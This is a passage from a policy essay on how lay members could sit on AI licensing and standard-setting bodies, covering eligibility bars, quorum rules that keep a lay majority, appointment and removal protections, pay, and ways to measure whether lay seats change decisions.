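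Earlier and smaller proposals also gave oversight to officials. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit powerful models to an Energy Department programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of private verifiers that is due in November 2026 and might also consider how the state could license them.

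If Congress wants lay members to vote on licences, it needs to give the decision to a committee instead of a single official. Lay members of an advisory committee would have less power than those at the HFEA.

### People whom AI has judged

Some AI systems already help decide who gets a job, a housing voucher or bail. Lenhart (2026) proposes that people subject to these decisions advise the agencies that buy or oversee the systems. Her memo, *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, was written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. She based the idea on the FDA's patient representatives. Her "decision subjects" would be lived-experience members, chosen because they know what the systems do to people.

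Agencies would find lay representatives through organisations that already work with them. For hiring software, they might recruit job seekers through employment centres and libraries. For education software, they might look for students, parents and teachers, particularly in poorer school districts. The representatives would become temporary government employees and receive training, including in how not to feel intimidated by experts. The FDA pays its patient representatives' travel costs and lost salary, which would matter a great deal to someone looking for work.

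Lenhart wants the government's purchasing agency to try this first, because companies might also apply the standards they meet for government contracts to their commercial products. Representatives would advise on questions such as what error rate is acceptable, what counts as an AI incident and what a company must disclose. FDA staff have described patients' views as "a value judgment overlay" on trial evidence, and a rejected applicant's view of an error rate could be described the same way.

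The representatives would only advise. Lenhart's sample legislation would require an agency to seek decision subjects' views and allow them to serve as temporary employees, but it would not guarantee them a seat or give them a vote. An agency could comply by inviting two people to a meeting and ignoring them. Lenhart recognises the danger of involving people for show, and wants every pilot to measure whether the representatives changed the final decisions, which most bodies with lay members have never tried to do.

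The FDA's programme has had other problems that AI could make worse. Patients have complained that they don't know whether they influenced anything, and because they work on particular drugs, they find it hard to raise problems that affect many drugs. Patients usually know what they are taking, but someone whom software rejected for a job may never find out that software was responsible, so those recruiting lay members would tend to miss the people with the least information. Lenhart answers the usual complaint about representation by saying that FDA representatives often belong to patient groups and can pass on other people's experience.

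Her proposal suits hiring software better than it suits the most advanced general-purpose models. A rejected job applicant can describe a bad decision from experience, but nobody has lived through a pandemic that an AI system helped to start, and almost everyone would be at risk from one. A body that licenses models to guard against that kind of danger would need lay members chosen for their independence.

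### Who writes the standards?

Auditors need standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that leading US companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards. Standards written that quickly will probably come from people who already know the subject, most of whom work for or alongside the companies.

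Europe's process is slower and more formal. The AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage the risks and allow for human oversight, but it leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, write the AI standards through a joint committee, and national standards bodies vote on the finished text.

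ANEC represents consumers in European standard-setting, and the European Trade Union Confederation represents workers. They can attend meetings, comment on drafts and submit opinions, but they can't vote on the final text. Consumer groups can also join the national committees that decide how each country votes, which may give them more influence if they have enough people to attend. EU law requires the standards organisations to encourage consumer and worker groups to take part, and the EU helps fund the European-level groups.

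Industry still has the advantage in money and time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the joint AI committee came from companies or consultancies. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute identified the time commitment and the opaque process as barriers for civil-society groups. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while a charity with one technology specialist would have to give up other work. Membership counts don't show whose wording survived, though, and finding that out would require comparing successive drafts with the comments each group submitted.

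NIST writes voluntary guidance and has no voting members. Anyone can comment on a draft, but NIST staff decide what to change. Through a pilot called Zero Drafts, NIST also gathers suggestions for an early text and then submits that text to private standards bodies. Contributors cannot vote on it. If the text goes to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national bodies vote, so an American consumer group would first have to influence the US position.

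Lenhart wants NIST to invite decision subjects, the people AI systems are used to make decisions about, to its meetings and let them suggest edits. She thinks they would contribute more to later standards for uses such as hiring or lending than to the first two Zero Drafts, on testing and documentation, because those drafts apply to AI in general. But she may underestimate what they could add to the general drafts. A general testing standard could determine whether developers must report errors separately for men and women, or for disabled people, and that rule might be copied into every later standard.

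There is little evidence that taking part changes the result. Lenhart cites Corbett and colleagues, who found in 2023 that many projects to involve the public in AI struggled to give people meaningful influence. That research covered participation in AI more widely, so it doesn't show how much influence ANEC or a commenter at NIST has had.

### Can anyone reopen a standard?

A formula in a standard can contain a value judgement that is easy to miss. Lenhart notes that there are several measures of fairness and that a system can't satisfy all of them at once. For example, software might screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would do the job well, but only 20 would in group B, perhaps because of worse schooling. In both groups, the software passes 80 per cent of the good candidates and 20 per cent of the others.

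| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates who pass | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Other candidates who pass | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of those passing who would do the job well | 80% | 50% |

The software makes mistakes at the same rate in each group, but an employer can trust a pass in group A much more than one in group B. Whether it is fair depends on whether fairness means equal error rates or a pass that means the same thing for everyone. A statistician can explain the conflict but can't say which kind of fairness matters more. Once a standard requires one of them, a company that chose the other may fail to meet it.

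Changing the standard later is hard because companies have by then designed products around it and auditors have trained staff to apply it. Companies that have paid to comply have a reason to oppose changes, even those that would help the public. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, which is a long time in AI. In Europe, a national government or the European Parliament can formally object to an official standard, but a consumer group has to persuade one of them to do so.

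A shorter review period would help. The June version of California's bill required the commission to review its standards every year. Under the signed law, the agency need only review its requirements and criteria "regularly". But frequent reviews favour organisations that can afford to keep sending people. A charity that struggled to attend the first time would have to come back every year.

Standards are a better use of a lay member's time than individual licences, provided the member joins before the engineers have agreed on what to measure. A bad licensing decision usually affects one applicant and ends when the licence does, but a bad standard can affect every company that follows it and everyone those companies assess with their systems.

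## What rules would a lay seat on an AI body need?

Suppose a country created an AI Licensing Board with eleven members. They would set the limits that advanced models have to meet and decide which companies could release them, while staff handled routine updates. Working through the board's rules shows where a lay seat can go wrong.

### Who could apply?

In plain words, the law might say that a lay member of the board:

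- has never helped to build an advanced AI model or held a senior post at a company that builds them
- has not, in the past five years, held any other job at an AI company or taken money to lobby, advise or campaign about AI
- owns no shares in an AI company, except through a broad fund such as a pension
- has no close relative who works for a company the board licenses
- does not run a business that depends on one of those companies
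- can use AI as much as they like

The draft combines a lifetime ban with a five-year one. *The Bar Complaints Committee*, part of a Northern Ireland law on complaints against barristers, excludes anyone who has ever been a solicitor or barrister from serving as a lay person. California uses both kinds of ban for its licensing boards. Public members can never have held a licence from the board, according to LegalFix's *Section 450.2* (2019), but Counsel Stack's *California § 450.5* (2026) bars other past work in the field only for the five years before appointment.

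The table applies each bar to five people, assuming that both bars cover paid work in AI and paid campaigning about it.

| Person | Lifetime bar | Five-year bar | Draft definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who built models and left an AI company in 2019 | Excluded | Can apply | Excluded |
| Shareholder who has never worked in AI | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply after selling the shares |
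| AI safety campaigner who left a paid job a year ago | Excluded | Excluded for four more years | Excluded for four more years |
| Software engineer who writes hotel booking systems | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply |
| Heavy user of AI | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply |

The draft limits the lifetime bar on lay membership to people who built AI models or held senior posts at AI companies, because a former researcher may still have close friends running the company after five years. Extending the lifetime bar to every job would exclude someone who once spent a summer cooking in an AI company's canteen. People barred for life could still apply for the board's professional seats, so the board wouldn't lose their knowledge.

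The definition would also exclude some of the industry's critics. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". He helped to build the industry's models, so he would be more useful to the board as an expert or a witness than as a lay member.

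Paid campaigners are the hardest case. They have never built AI systems, but like company lobbyists they have had a position to defend, so the draft makes both groups wait five years before applying. Unpaid supporters of a campaign could apply immediately. Without them, the board might face the complaint MPs made about the HFEA, that all its members came from one side of the moral argument.

California bars public members from having any financial interest in an organisation their board regulates, according to Justia's *Section 450.3* (2022). A strict version of this rule for AI could exclude almost everyone with a pension, since large funds own shares in AI companies. The draft exempts holdings in those funds and requires members to sell any other shares they have in AI companies.

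An engineer can apply for a lay seat even if AI writes most of her code. But her employer might become an "AI company" if it started selling an automated receptionist, so the law would have to define that term.

Heavy users are more of a problem when they are businesses. California lets a public member be a customer of a licence holder if their purchases make up no more than 2 per cent of the licence holder's business (*Business and Professions Code section 450*, Public.Law). That limit works for a dentist's patients, but a customer could spend $200 million a year with an AI company that earned $10 billion and still qualify. The test in the draft is instead how much the customer depends on the company.

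### How many lay members?

The table shows the results of four common rules, and how many professionals the lay members would have to persuade if they agreed with each other and everyone voted.

| Rule | Lay members | Professional members | Professional votes needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lay seat | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| At least one third | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Parity | Impossible with eleven; 6 on a board of twelve | 6 on a board of twelve | 1 |
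| Majority | At least 6 | At most 5 | None |

A lay majority of six to five is easily lost. If one lay member has flu and another has to leave the room because her employer is negotiating a contract with the applicant, the professionals outnumber the lay members five to four.

This would happen fairly often. If each member independently missed one meeting in ten, a board with six lay members and five professionals would lack a lay majority at nearly a third of meetings. Most of those would be ties, but professionals would outnumber lay members at about 7 per cent of all meetings. With seven lay members and four professionals, the board would lack a lay majority at fewer than 2 per cent of meetings. The imaginary board therefore has seven lay members. This leaves one fewer seat for a specialist, on a board that needs to understand machine learning, hacking and biology.

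### A quorum rule that protects the majority

Many bodies require a minimum number of lay people at each meeting, but this doesn't guarantee a lay majority. The Bar Standards Board (2025), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, normally has one more lay member than barristers. Its quorum is five, including at least three lay members and two barristers. If it had six lay members and five barristers, a meeting of three lay members and all five barristers would be valid. The disciplinary committee for vets has the same weakness, because its quorum of five must include only two lay people (*Preliminary Investigation and Disciplinary Committees*, 2021).

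A proportional quorum rule can also fail. *Quorum and Voting*, a rule of the American financial regulator FINRA, requires a majority of one FINRA council's members to attend, including at least half of those from outside the industry. On a board of six lay members and five professionals, such a rule would again allow a meeting of three lay members and five professionals, leaving the lay members outnumbered.

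The HFEA leaves the matter to its chair's discretion. A stricter rule for the AI board could read:

> The board can decide a matter only if at least six members vote, at least two of them are professionals, and lay voters outnumber professional voters. The secretary must count again before each vote, after anyone with a conflict of interest has left. If lay members are not in the majority, trained reserves take the empty lay places. If there are too few reserves, the professionals draw lots to decide which of them will not vote, though those members may still speak.

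If four lay members and four professionals attended and no reserve was free, one professional would stand aside, leaving seven people to vote. If only three lay members came, the board would have to find a reserve or wait. Only two professionals could vote without ending the lay majority, and those five votes would be one short of the required six. The reserves also make it harder for lay members to block a decision by not attending.

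Counting the members present again before each vote has a precedent in Northern Ireland, where *Procedure for investigation by discipline committee* suspends a hearing for as long as too few are present.

The rule should also apply to votes by email and, with smaller numbers, to committees. It should be written into the statute. *The Legal Services Board* (2022) lets the body that oversees lawyers' regulators set its own quorum, and an AI board with that freedom could drop the rule the first time it caused a delay.

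### Appointing members and keeping them independent

The chair and deputy would both be lay. Whoever ran a meeting would have to ask for lay members' views before the specialists gave theirs, because professionals at the guideline meetings about very ill babies rarely asked what lay members thought. The minutes would have to record an answer to every question a lay member asked. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1977 Tenerife air disaster, in which a junior officer doubted the captain but did not insist. Captains now have to answer a co-pilot's doubts.

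An independent panel would draw up a shortlist for each seat, and ministers could choose only from that list. The US government's vaccine advisory committee shows the need for this. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members and picked replacements without the usual screening. In March 2026 a judge blocked 13 of his appointees and invalidated votes the new committee had taken, AJMC (2026) reported. According to History of Vaccines, the judge noted that only about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience of vaccines. A company that had lost a licence could make a similar complaint about a head teacher on an AI board, so the law should state that some seats are for people from outside the field.

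Members would serve one six-year term, so nobody would need to seek reappointment. If the terms were staggered, about two seats would become vacant each year, and a new government would need more than three years to choose a majority. The board would publish each term's end date. Legal Futures reported that problems with appointments to barristers' disciplinary tribunals cast doubt on hundreds of decisions, and that some members had allegedly sat after their terms ended. A court rejected the resulting challenges, but a public list of end dates might have prevented them.

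Rules on removal are the hardest to get right in the United States. In January 2025 President Trump fired three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism policies. That left one member, and the board needs three to open an investigation or issue a report, according to Lawfare. A judge ruled that allowing such firings would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", Newsday reported. The appeals court decided to wait for a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

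The president won that case on 29 June 2026. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not limit the president's power to fire a trade commissioner, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A federal board that licensed AI would probably use executive power too, so the president could dismiss its lay members whatever the statute said about their terms. The ruling doesn't stop states or other countries from protecting their own boards' lay members. On the imaginary board, eight of the other ten members would have to agree to remove someone, for a reason listed in the law, so neither the lay members nor the professionals could do it alone.

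### Pay, training and advice

The board would pay lay and professional members the same daily rate. Unpaid seats, like those on the Confidentiality Advisory Group, discourage people who would lose wages by serving. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which proposes a citizen body to oversee AI in public spaces, recommends childcare, translation and plain-language papers as well as pay.

The source of the money matters too. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen approved Enron's accounts before both firms collapsed. AI companies would therefore pay a levy into a common fund and have no say over who received the money. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit each contributor to 20 per cent of such a fund. The fund would then need at least five contributors, and because there are so few leading developers, taxpayers might have to make up the difference.

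New members would train for several days before they could vote. The doctor who led the 2019 Tennessee hearing on a convicted drug trafficker had received only two hours of orientation. The companies should not provide the training.

The board would also need its own budget for technical advice. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI board that relied on an applicant's tests would be taking a similar risk, and its lay members would be the least able to notice a misleading result. Lay members should hear from two outside specialists who disagree, as the residents of Cambridge did. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people who can do this work have often worked for a laboratory or will later work for one, so they recommend that overseers declare their interests and wait before going to work for a laboratory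 they have overseen.

### Secrets and dissent

All members and reserves would go through the same security vetting. Without clearance, a lay member could not have compared the two federal notices about encryption flaws before they went out. Because vetting could also keep out critics, a judge should hear appeals from anyone refused clearance. The board would publish a list of each time anyone withheld information from members, without revealing the information.

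The body would publish the members' names and votes with each decision, and any member who disagreed could publish their reasons. Otherwise, as with Kate Brian and the gene-editing decision, nobody could tell what a lay member had contributed. *The urban right to AI* also recommends recording disagreement instead of treating it as a failure.

If names are published, a lay member who votes against one of the world's richest companies may face abuse or a lawsuit. For decisions inside AI companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep objectors' names from the public, so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. A board member holds public power, so she can't expect the same anonymity, but the state should pay her legal costs.

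### How does *Who Can Say No?* compare?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a different kind of body, which would ask AI developers and the funds that invest in them who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A satisfactory answer would include a named person, a date, a number and evidence that someone had used or tested the power to stop the system. If nobody had used or tested it, the organisation would have to say so. The body would publish its judgement of each answer, but it would not test models or grant licences.

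It would have five to seven named members. One would come from each of these fields:

- AI safety research
- public health, or another field used to holding people to account
- institutional investment
- law or supervision
- an industry that uses AI

The proposal reserves no seat for a lay member. A public health doctor or a lawyer could meet the draft definition above, but they would be appointed for their expertise. Choosing members by field guarantees a range of knowledge and makes appointments harder to rig than a vague call for "independent" people. It also means that every member is a senior professional. The proposal does not specify who would choose the first members.

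Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of their colleagues could remove them. That protects them from ministers and companies, but on a body of five, three members could still expel a persistent dissenter. The Bar Standards Board has a similar power to resolve that one of its own members is unfit. Requiring eight votes out of ten, as on the imaginary board, would make it much harder to expel a dissenter.

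The body would be a private foundation or association, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands, so no president could fire its members. Its private status would also mean that companies could ignore its verdicts. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### How would anyone know whether the seats worked?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the most informative measure of control is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The imaginary board could apply this to its lay members by having a clerk log each question they ask and whether it leads to a new condition, a different limit, a delay or a refusal. Members might start asking trivial questions to improve their score, so outside researchers should read a sample of the transcripts and judge which changes mattered.

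Recorded dissents are harder to interpret. If lay members never disagreed with the professionals, they might be deferring to them, or the cases might have been easy. Researchers could look at what happened after each dissent. Repeated objections to licences that later led to serious incidents would be good evidence of lay members' judgement, although most dangerous releases will probably never cause a disaster.

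The best test would compare decisions made with and without lay members. For a random sample of files, two separate all-professional panels would each write and seal a decision before the board met. The test needs two panels because groups of experts can disagree even without lay members. If the board differed from those panels much more often than the panels differed from each other, the lay members would probably be the reason.

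There are few AI companies, so it would take a long time to find out whether lay members change decisions. Even if they changed one decision in ten, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing no change in 20 applications. Researchers could add invented applications to get a larger sample.

Lay members may change decisions for the worse, so before the board's first meeting the researchers should write down what they would count as improvement and what they would count as failure. Improvement might mean fewer serious incidents, clearer reasons, or risk limits closer to what the public says it would accept. If the board and the professional panels still agreed on nearly everything after five years, and lay members' questions had rarely changed the conditions or the reasons, the government would have little reason to keep paying for seven lay seats.
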